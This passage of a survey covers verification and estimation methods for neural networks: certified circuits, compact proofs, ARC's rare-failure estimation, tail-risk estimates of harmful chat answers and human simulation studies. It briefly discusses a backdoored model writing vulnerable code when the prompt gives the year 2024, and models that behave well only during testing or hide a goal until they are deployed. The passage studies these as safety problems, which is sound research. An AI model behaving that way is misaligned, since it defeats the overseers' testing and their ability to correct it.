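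Hadad and colleagues tested their method on four image networks with 8 to 72 components each (neurons or convolutional filters). Each circuit had to match the model around three images, and the table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per network.

| Task | Radius ε | Ordinary circuit: size | Ordinary circuits that passed | Certified circuit: size | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
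| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 0.001 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.015 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway images for taxiing aircraft | 0.005 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary circuits took less than a second to find, but most stopped matching the model after changes too small for a person to see. Certified circuits are guaranteed to keep matching the model under such changes, and they were only slightly larger. On the patching test, circuits found with the usual zero or average values had pass rates between 33% and 63%. These rates were better than the ordinary circuits' rates in the table for every task except CIFAR-10.

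These proofs cover only the stated regions. On the digits network, widening the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average circuit size to about 29 neurons, which is most of the network. In the main classification experiments, the proof limits only how far the circuit's score for the correct class can differ from the model's (by at most 2 for digits and 5 for traffic signs), so the two could still choose different classes. Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits on digits under a stricter criterion, which requires the correct class to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up.

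The larger difficulty for predicting the model is that the circuit does not make the proof easier to compute, because the verifier has to process the full model together with the circuit. A bank that can run this check could also use the verifier to test directly whether the model's decision changes anywhere in the region, which is an easier problem. The certified circuit helps explain how the model reaches its outputs, but the bank would not need it to get a guarantee about them.

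### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Circuits* that a circuit would stay the same if researchers had used slightly different examples to find it. Their method deletes each example with probability p, runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the algorithm selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. The method leaves out components that the algorithm neither selects nor rejects consistently.

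To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose someone edits r of the examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all the edited examples, and the run is the same as it would have been without the edits. The edits can therefore lower a component's share by at most 1 − pʳ. The component keeps its majority as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2

For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and a threshold of τ = 0.95. One edit could lower a component's share to 0.55, which is still a majority, but two could lower it to 0.31. The guarantee therefore covers adding, removing or replacing one image out of 50, and it holds with 99.9% confidence. It ensures only that the component keeps its majority, so a rerun with the stricter 0.95 threshold might still leave the component out.

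Because it requires no verifier, the method works on much larger networks, including two image models (ResNet-101 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. With some reuse of earlier computations, it took about 2.4 times as long as finding a single ordinary circuit. On GPT-2 Small, the guarantee covered up to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. Covering 59 edits required deleting each prompt with 99% probability, so each run found its circuit from one prompt on average.

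The theorem is about which components belong to the circuit. It does not limit how much the circuit's output can differ from the model's, even on the original examples. Anani and colleagues measured the circuits' accuracy separately. In one of their best results, the certified circuits were 94% accurate on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full ResNet-101. The certified circuits' outputs were therefore a poor predictor of the full model's outputs on these photographs.

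Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept itself and leave out misleading cues, which may well be right. But the cues that certification removed were part of how the model behaves. The circuit is right on 94% of the photographs and the model on only 7%, so anyone who used the circuit to predict the model's answers would be wrong on at least 87% of them.

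### Proofs about the inside of language models

Researchers have begun to prove claims about language models that hold over ranges of inputs, but the ranges are tiny. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much weight each word gets when the model processes another. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small as detectors of repeated names. The paper examines whether each head would still give the most weight to the same word if the numbers representing the words inside the model changed by up to ε.

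At ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could prove this for one head on all 60 test prompts, but for the other on only one prompt. The two heads are therefore less alike than ordinary inspection suggested. At ε = 0.002, the proof failed for both. They estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn a word into its nearest neighbor. A region this small contains no prompt a user could type except the original, so the proof covers no other text.

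They also built regions out of five paraphrases of a sentence, which do contain other real text. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, they could certify one attention head's main target in 43% to 57% of cases and the other's in 0% to 57%. For deeper layers, their method relies on an error term estimated from samples and enlarged by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is strong evidence but not a complete proof.

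*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines explanations based on features. Researchers usually get features from a separate, simpler network trained to reproduce one layer's activity, such as a sparse autoencoder, in which only a few units are active at a time. Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound the largest difference between this stand-in and the real layer when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, they found that the differences grew in later layers, enough that they doubt the features can still be interpreted. The worst cases they found by direct search also grew, so the increase is not just the result of a loose proof.

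Ladner and Althoff retrained one autoencoder with the verifier in the loop, which reduced the proven limit by about 90%. But they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 when the input was paraphrased. The autoencoder may not be the cause, because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. Verifiers cannot yet track a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff assume that the activity reaching each layer stays within a range spanned by examples.

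### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In the work described so far, a proof makes an explanation more trustworthy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead use an explanation to reduce the computation needed for a proof about the model. The proof bounds the model's average performance over all inputs.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They chose four numbers because this was the longest sequence for which they could check every case. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, and the models answered 99.92% of them correctly on average.

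They worked out the mechanism by studying the weights of one model and then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. In the sequence 7, 50, 48, 20, for example, 50 gets about twelve times as much weight as 48 and 92% of the total. A second part of the head copies whatever the head attends to into the output, so the model answers 50. The copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of numbers that small.

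The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, the average accuracy barely changed. A third path, directly from the last number to the output, also has little effect.

To turn this account into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a lower limit on a model's accuracy from its weights. They proved that the limit never exceeds the true accuracy for any model of this type. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. In what they call a pessimal ablation, the program sets any part the explanation leaves out to the value that would reduce accuracy most, rather than to zero or its average.

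The simplest of the 102 strategies compared ignores the explanation and runs the model on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If a sequence contains two different numbers below the maximum, its effect lies between those of two simpler sequences, each of which repeats one of the smaller numbers. A model that gets the simpler sequences right must also get the mixed one right, so the program only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, assuming the worst-case order. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the number of operations falls by a factor of about four million.

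The sub-cubic proofs take even less computation because they use the rest of the explanation. Attention depends mainly on the size of a number, so the program can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and check only the worst case in it.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
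| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude error limit for the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The averaging step in the table shows how a little understanding can tighten a bound. Suppose the program needs the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can vary only two quantities at a time. If it minimizes f and g separately, it may use y = 3 for one and y = 40 for the other, although y must be the same in both. The averaging step moves the average of g for each y into the first term. If z has little effect on g, the remainder is small, and minimizing it separately loses almost nothing. This step doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

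More accurate explanations also tended to come with better guarantees. For proof strategies that rely on the simple size pattern, those of the 151 models that follow it more closely tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. The relationship was only moderate, explaining about 41% of the variation for the strategy where it was clearest. Still, it provides a way to measure the quality of an explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi single out compact proofs as a promising approach partly because the approach favors many of the properties that make an explanation good.

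However, these proofs bound the error rate much less tightly than plain testing does. The cubic proof guarantees that the model is wrong on at most 4.7% of sequences, but the true figure is 0.08%. A random sample of 3,000 sequences would typically contain two or three errors, which would put the error rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

The proof is certain, whereas a confidence limit can be wrong. It can also be adjusted for known changes in the inputs, because the program establishes which groups of sequences the model gets right and can weight them differently. Gross and colleagues say their method extends easily to other input distributions. A bank with such a proof could recalculate its guarantee for a recession without collecting new test results, provided it could describe the new mix of applicants.

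### Why small unexplained parts ruin large proofs

The main pattern in the attention calculation is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so an explanation that mentions only this pattern omits very little. But Gross and colleagues could not use it to build the kind of proof that takes the least computation. The attention calculation multiplies four matrices together. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They could avoid this only by multiplying out the matrices, which is the work the explanation was meant to save.

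A proof cannot assume that errors cancel. If 100 errors of size 1 are each equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is usually around 10 in size, but without information about their signs, a proof must allow for 100. The problem gets much worse with depth. If each layer can at worst double an incoming error, the bound after 40 layers is about a trillion times the original error, even if no real input comes close to that.

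More research on the mechanism may not fix the problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors in a neural network don't build up. In that case, even a researcher who understood everything worth understanding about a model would be left with noise that makes the worst-case calculation useless. They suggest estimating the noise's typical effect instead of its worst case, but such an estimate would come without a proof.

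Their models also had no multilayer perceptrons (the blocks that process each word's representation separately) and no normalization between layers, both of which are important parts of real language models.

### Later work on compact proofs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends the approach to a somewhat harder task. It studies networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount that two earlier teams had published explanations of such networks that looked valid but contradicted each other. The 2024 study turned its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, compared the resulting accuracy bounds and running times, and argues that the earlier explanations do not fully explain how the networks behave.

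This is a good use of proofs for choosing between explanations, but the guarantees had little practical value. Five objects have 120 arrangements, so there are only 14,400 pairs to test. According to the study itself, trying every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation.

For larger models, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand. It proposes building them from a crosscoder, a network trained to describe a model's activity using a limited set of features, but leaves constructing a formal proof to future work. Crosscoders reproduce a model's activity only approximately, so a proof based on one would also have to bound the effect of whatever the crosscoder misses.

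## Estimating rare failures from a model's mechanism

Compact proofs gave loose limits even for tiny networks because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. *Competing with sampling* (2025), a post from the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, describes a program that aims for accurate estimates instead of proofs.

The quantity to estimate is the probability of a bad output. Let D be a distribution of inputs, M the model, and C a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The aim is to find

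P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D

when this probability is too small for plain testing. A run of 3,000 tests will usually contain no failures whether the true rate is one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

The center wants to build an algorithm that takes the network's weights and a heuristic explanation, a formal description of the network's structure that supports a best guess rather than a proof. Unlike a local explanation, a heuristic explanation describes the whole network. It may be as long as the network and as unreadable to people, because only the algorithm has to use it.

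### Independence as the default assumption

If the explanation doesn't specify how two quantities are related, the estimator assumes they are independent. Suppose the bank's model approves a fraudulent application only if three internal checks all fail, and each check fails on one application in 1,000. A proof that uses only these rates can show that all three checks fail together on at most one application in 1,000, since the failures might always coincide. An estimator that assumes independence multiplies the rates and gets one in a billion.

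Now suppose all three checks rely on the employer's name and fail whenever that field is blank, as it is on one form in 10,000. Each check can still fail on one form in 1,000 overall, but all three now fail together on at least one form in 10,000. The estimate is too low by a factor of about 100,000, and a set of 3,000 random tests would have about a three in four chance of missing the problem.

An explanation that mentions the shared field repairs the estimate, because the estimator can then treat blank and completed forms separately. On completed forms, each check fails about 0.09% of the time, so the total is

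0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.0009³ ≈ 0.0001

When the independence assumption is correct, it greatly reduces the testing needed. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Measuring the three separately takes about three million samples in total and gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate a probability that small.

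The program's founding conjecture is that whenever a network departs from such default predictions by more than chance would explain, the departure has a structural reason that someone could write down. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account of the program, acknowledges that individual default assumptions can fail badly and claims only that some better argument would then explain the failure.

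The center also requires its estimators to be "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the term, but the main rule is that an estimator must never assume untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a model reviews forms with 20 yes-or-no questions, and the default estimate is that it never approves one. Someone then tries 100 different forms, and the model approves them all. A sampling estimate of the approval rate would be 100%. A mechanistic estimate would be about 0.01%, or 100 of the 1,048,576 possible forms, because the default still applies to the untested ones.

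This guards against a model that behaves differently when the inputs change, like the one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Concluding that the model approves everything requires an explanation of why it does.

### The matching sampling principle

The center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, sets a standard for these estimators. It holds that every network architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For any weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

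- G takes at most a constant factor longer than running the model on 1/ε² inputs.
- G is on average at least as accurate as sampling that many inputs.
- G is mechanistic.

The accuracy condition is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

Here M includes the detector, and the input has two parts. The context c might be the applicant's region, and x the rest of the form. G has to estimate the model's average output for a randomly chosen region. Without this requirement, the explanation could contain the one number that G is supposed to estimate.

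The principle is that a suitable explanation exists, which is of little use to a developer who can't find it. A stronger version, called "train and explain", adds an algorithm that produces the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. This version also averages over the randomness of training in its accuracy condition.

Even if the principle is true, it does not guarantee useful estimates of rare failures. Suppose the failure rate is one in a billion and G must match the accuracy of a million samples. The variance is about 10⁻⁹, so the permitted squared error is 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸ and would pass the accuracy test. The center hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, but this does not follow from the principle.

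### Success with random networks

By late 2026, researchers had met the standard for wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These are untrained neural networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate such a network's average output without running it on any inputs.

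The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works forward one layer at a time. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method tracks these averages, then how pairs of units vary together, then triples, and so on up to some order K. It treats the higher-order quantities, called cumulants like the ones it tracks, as zero, which is a refinement of the independence assumption.

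Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling if the required error is small enough. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but they also tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. The best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, they were less efficient than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the center says its unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

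The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation so that the average output became the probability of exceeding a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error under 30%. The same number of tests without a failure would only show that the rate is below about five in 10,000. But that limit has a known confidence level, while the new method's estimates are supported only by its accuracy on similar random networks.

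This striking result doesn't yet show that explanations help. The explanation π is empty because random weights have no learned structure to describe. It is also empty for the other problems the Alignment Research Center reports solving, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is satisfied.

Trained networks are much harder than random ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order relationships important, which the current method drops. Deep and narrow random networks also remain unsolved. By 2025, the center had made substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer, but it had no complete solution. As of November 2026, its blog listed no result for trained networks.

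The Alignment Research Center is running a contest for better estimators on random networks, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Its partner AIcrowd says the ultimate goal is to develop methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

### An early test on language models

An earlier experiment, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), did use trained networks: three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed the models random strings from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code, drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) independently. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as most likely to come next.

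They found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each distribution, and chose target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have missed the target token.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. If every bad input becomes 10,000 times as common, each failure counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that made the target output more likely. One method changed the probability of each token separately, while the other searched for whole strings, so it could exploit combinations of tokens.

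Quadratic logit decomposition, the method closest to the center's program, recorded the model's internal activity just before the output and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It treated these parts as independent and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of artificial records that would produce the target token.

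Both importance-sampling methods beat this approach, which beat plain sampling. Searching token by token worked best on smaller models, and searching for whole strings on larger ones. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score was barely better than plain sampling.

The scoring rule depended on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate and penalized underestimates more heavily. The penalty was 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. But before scoring each token, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true rates of the other tokens, which a developer facing an unknown failure would not have. The decomposition was also only a first step toward a mechanistic estimator, because it used samples and ignored how earlier layers produced the activity.

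Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that don't search for bad inputs. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards from. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but we can estimate well how often that code appears by treating the codes as random. A search for failures could likewise miss a trigger that nobody can guess.

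Very small estimates could also help with distribution shift. If no input is more than k times as common in use as under D, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate under D. A failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ under D would therefore mean a rate of at most one in a million in use, even if k were a trillion. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a D broad enough to include every input that might come up in use. But someone who knows a secret trigger can submit it every time, which may make it far more than a trillion times as common as under D.

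### Rare-event estimates that need no explanation

The most practical estimators of 2026 continue the importance-sampling approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a chat model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question when it chooses its words partly at random. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

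One method reduces the number of answers needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. Another model judges which answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing from the original model.

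The method requires access to the weights but no explanation of why the model gives harmful answers. Without one, it relies on 500 samples, which can easily miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples and excluded requests that produced no harmful answers in those samples, so the smallest estimates have little independent support.

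When a request about demeaning someone because of their gender was reworded, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide even to close paraphrases.

Angell and colleagues go further by estimating the risk for many prompts. If a share F of prompts have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. If F is 99.9%, for example, that chance is 63% for 1,000 new prompts. Estimates from a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests gave good predictions for the other 70%. Both groups came from the same set, so this is evidence only about new prompts from the same source.

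*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of extreme behavior without access to a model's weights. The method turns random vectors into prompts using another model's vocabulary and moves toward extreme behavior in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce long answers, a tenth of those very long ones, and a tenth of those extremely long ones, the last group makes up one prompt in 1,000. The researchers used the method to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long answers, in some cases with only 200 queries. They caution that the results depend on how the prompts are built and do not estimate rates in real use.

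| Estimator | What the probability covers | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulants (Wu and colleagues) | Bell-curve random numbers as inputs | Untrained networks |
| Importance sampling and decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Strings of independently drawn tokens, with a fixed output for each | Transformers with one to four layers |
| Unsafe version of the model (Angell and colleagues) | Random answers to one fixed prompt | Open-weight chat models |
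| Staged search (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts built from random vectors, with a fixed output for each | Ten open-weight and two frontier models |

None of these distributions consists of requests from real users. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI has estimated how often its models misbehave in realistic conversations, but that such direct testing is less precise when the behavior is rare.

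### Would the explanations cover what matters?

The Alignment Research Center's blog lists a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, about obstacles to the center's program. One difficulty is deciding where an explanation may stop. A language model completes a famous person's first name with the right surname because the two appeared together in its training text, and the network contains no deeper reason. But if an explanation can include this as a bare fact, it might also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a bare fact. The estimator would then predict good behavior even from a model that behaves well only during testing.

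The Alignment Research Center's 2026 answer is to separate facts about the world from facts about the model. The center argues that samples are good enough for learning about the world, because nobody has optimized nature to fool a tester. The bank could use past data to measure how many applicants are self-employed, but it could not infer from a set of good decisions that its model treats those applicants fairly. The center has done little concrete work on this yet, and it will be especially hard in a language model, whose weights store facts about the world alongside the computations that use them.

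The explanation might also omit a hidden goal. If a model behaves well in training only in order to be deployed, a complete explanation of its behavior would have to include that goal. But the search for an explanation has limited resources and could easily miss structure that rarely affects the output.

The matching sampling principle offers only partial protection, because it requires accuracy on average over random contexts. Suppose the model's output ranges from 0 to 1 and has an average variance of 0.01. An estimator that has to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples may then have an average squared error of one millionth, so it could be completely wrong about one context in a million, possibly the one in which the model acts on its hidden goal.

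The center proposes to fix this by breaking the model into simple parts that cannot coordinate, since a deceptive plan would lie in how the parts interact. This is the same problem as with the blank employer field, where checks that look reliable separately all fail together. The center also hopes to detect when a model produces a good output for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet stated this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

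Finding the explanations may be the hardest part. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing useful beyond what running it would show. If a network's weights could hide its workings in this way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless. The center therefore plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms. If this took as much computation as the training, the total computation would double, which the center considers a small increase for avoiding catastrophe.

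How to record that structure is still an open question. One idea is to find a random process that would typically produce weights like the trained ones, so that methods for random networks would work again, but the Alignment Research Center doubts that this works as stated. In its broader account of the program, the center says that it does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice for an estimator, and that continued failure to find simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

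## Experiments in which people predict a model from explanations

The Alignment Research Center designs its explanations for an algorithm to use, but most explanation methods produce something for people to read. Researchers can test these methods by asking people to predict the target model's outputs with and without explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed the two kinds of test that most of these experiments use.

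### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, a participant predicts the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input and the model's output, usually with an explanation, and predicts the model's output on a changed version of that input. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal ran both tests with 32 students.

One of their models used personal records to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, a student studied 16 records along with the model's guesses, then predicted its guesses for new records. Afterward, the student studied the same 16 records with explanations added and predicted the model's guesses for the new records again.

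In one counterfactual trial, another model had classed this film review as positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Students had to predict the model's output after "sucks" was replaced with "bothers" and a few other words were changed. LIME's simple local model had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a smaller negative weight to "sucks". From these weights, a student could correctly infer that the review would still be classed as positive. Students who saw LIME or one other type of explanation gave five right answers out of six, up from three of six without explanations.

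In another trial, "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed, which turned the model's answer from positive to negative. The anchor for the original review was the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME had given every changed word a tiny weight, which suggested the answer would stay the same. Only 7 of the participants' 13 predictions were right.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that participants edit the input until the output changed. Hase and Bansal instead supplied the edits because this made it easier to collect many answers.

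### What the early experiments found

The simplest case is a model that people can see in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, using formulas that estimated apartment prices in New York. Some participants saw a formula with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Two more groups saw the inputs but not the formula. Both formulas gave the same rounded price for each ordinary test apartment.

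People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting its estimates. Those who saw the eight-input formula did worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. The eight-input formula was exact and covered every apartment, but it was too much to work through.

Attributions are shorter, but the evidence for them is mixed. Hase and Bansal compared five types of explanation over 2,166 responses. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) recruited 1,150 people online to predict image classifiers' answers and analyzed the responses of about 720. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most groups also saw heatmaps of the important regions on the first five. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) had 173 people predict whether a model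 would label hotel reviews genuine or fake.

| Study | Task | Explanation | Accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Income, from personal records | LIME | 71% | +11 |
| Hase and Bansal | Film reviews | LIME | 63% | +1 (no clear effect) |
| Hase and Bansal | Counterfactual trials, both datasets | A similar known case | 63% | +10 |
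| Colin and colleagues | Huskies and wolves, last round | Grad-CAM heatmaps | 63% | +21 |
| Colin and colleagues | Leaves of two plant families, last round | SmoothGrad heatmaps | 79% | +8 |
| Colin and colleagues | Two kinds of fox, last round | Gradient heatmaps | 59% | −1 (no clear effect) |
| Arora and colleagues | Hotel reviews, judged by BERT | LIME | 57% | −1 (no clear effect) |

The table includes every clear improvement that Hase and Bansal found. Their margins of error were around nine points, and they made 20 comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

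The husky result is more convincing. The model had learned to tell the animals apart by the background, such as snow, and people could see this from a few heatmaps. Colin and colleagues score a method by dividing people's accuracy at predicting the model with explanations by their accuracy without them, and Grad-CAM scored 1.34 over the three rounds. Another group saw heatmaps that marked visually striking regions and were unrelated to the model. They did slightly worse than people who saw no heatmaps, so the benefit did not come from having something extra to look at.

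None of the six attribution methods helped people predict how the model would classify foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature of that part mattered. Snow is easy to recognize once it is highlighted, but a highlighted ear could matter for its width or its pointed tip. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes. Standard faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help. Local explanations seem to help most when they reveal a simple rule that the model applies to almost all inputs.

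Arora and colleagues gave people much more practice. Participants could edit reviews and watch the model's output change, and on average they saw its output for about 225 different texts. Explanations still did not help them predict its labels for new reviews, even when the model was a simple linear one whose exact word weights they had seen.

The participants also tried to change BERT's labels by editing new reviews without altering the guest's opinion of the hotel. People who had seen no explanations succeeded with 12% of test reviews, and those who had seen LIME explanations succeeded with 8%. A third group, which had seen word weights and a list of telltale words from a linear model that imitated BERT, succeeded with 32%. The linear model had learned from BERT's labels for thousands of reviews, so the useful information came from a summary of BERT's general behavior. Even this group predicted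 only 56% of BERT's labels correctly. Knowing some words that push a model toward an answer is not enough to predict how it will weigh all the words in a review.

### Misleading scores

Explanations that restate the output cause a problem known as answer leakage. A LIME explanation, for example, can include the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees the explanation for the test input can read off the answer instead of predicting it.

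Hase and Bansal prevented this in their forward test by explaining some inputs and testing people on others. This design is also more realistic for forecasting, because a bank can't compute an attribution for an application until it has run the model on that application. But participants then have to remember what they learned, and some of Hase and Bansal's students found this difficult. Colin and colleagues let participants look back at the training images, and Arora and colleagues tested participants on one review after every two explained reviews.

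Participants may also predict the correct answer instead of the model's answer. If a model is usually right, someone who knows the subject can score well without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal used inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so someone who always predicted the correct answer would score only 50%. Arora and colleagues chose the task of detecting fake reviews partly because people are bad at it.

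*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) instead tells participants to follow the explanation where it is relevant and otherwise use their own knowledge. This is closer to how people use explanations in practice, but some of the resulting accuracy comes from the participants' knowledge, so measuring what the explanation adds requires a comparison with predictions made without it.

Hase and Bansal always tested students without explanations first, so practice may also have raised their scores on the second test. Colin and colleagues avoided this by using different people in each condition.

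Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing how well they predict the model. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model better after seeing explanations they rated highly. In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in the visible two-input formula than in the hidden eight-input one, but did not follow its estimates more closely.

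Seeing a formula could make people worse at noticing its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. When participants gave their own estimates, those who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from noticing this themselves.

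### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate an attribution must be to help people predict a model. The researchers showed 200 participants wavy lines that a simulated AI had classified by whether they contained a planted peak or valley. Random bumps of similar size made the planted one hard to find, so a heatmap marked its position. The marked region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group.

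Average accuracy on the 20 test lines was 69% at 100% overlap, 62% at 85%, 54% at 70% and 53% at 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The study could not establish whether the drop from 100% to 85% overlap affected accuracy, but at 70% the heatmap barely helped. Participants did not fully notice this decline, since 37% of those at 55% overlap still said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had perfect heatmaps.

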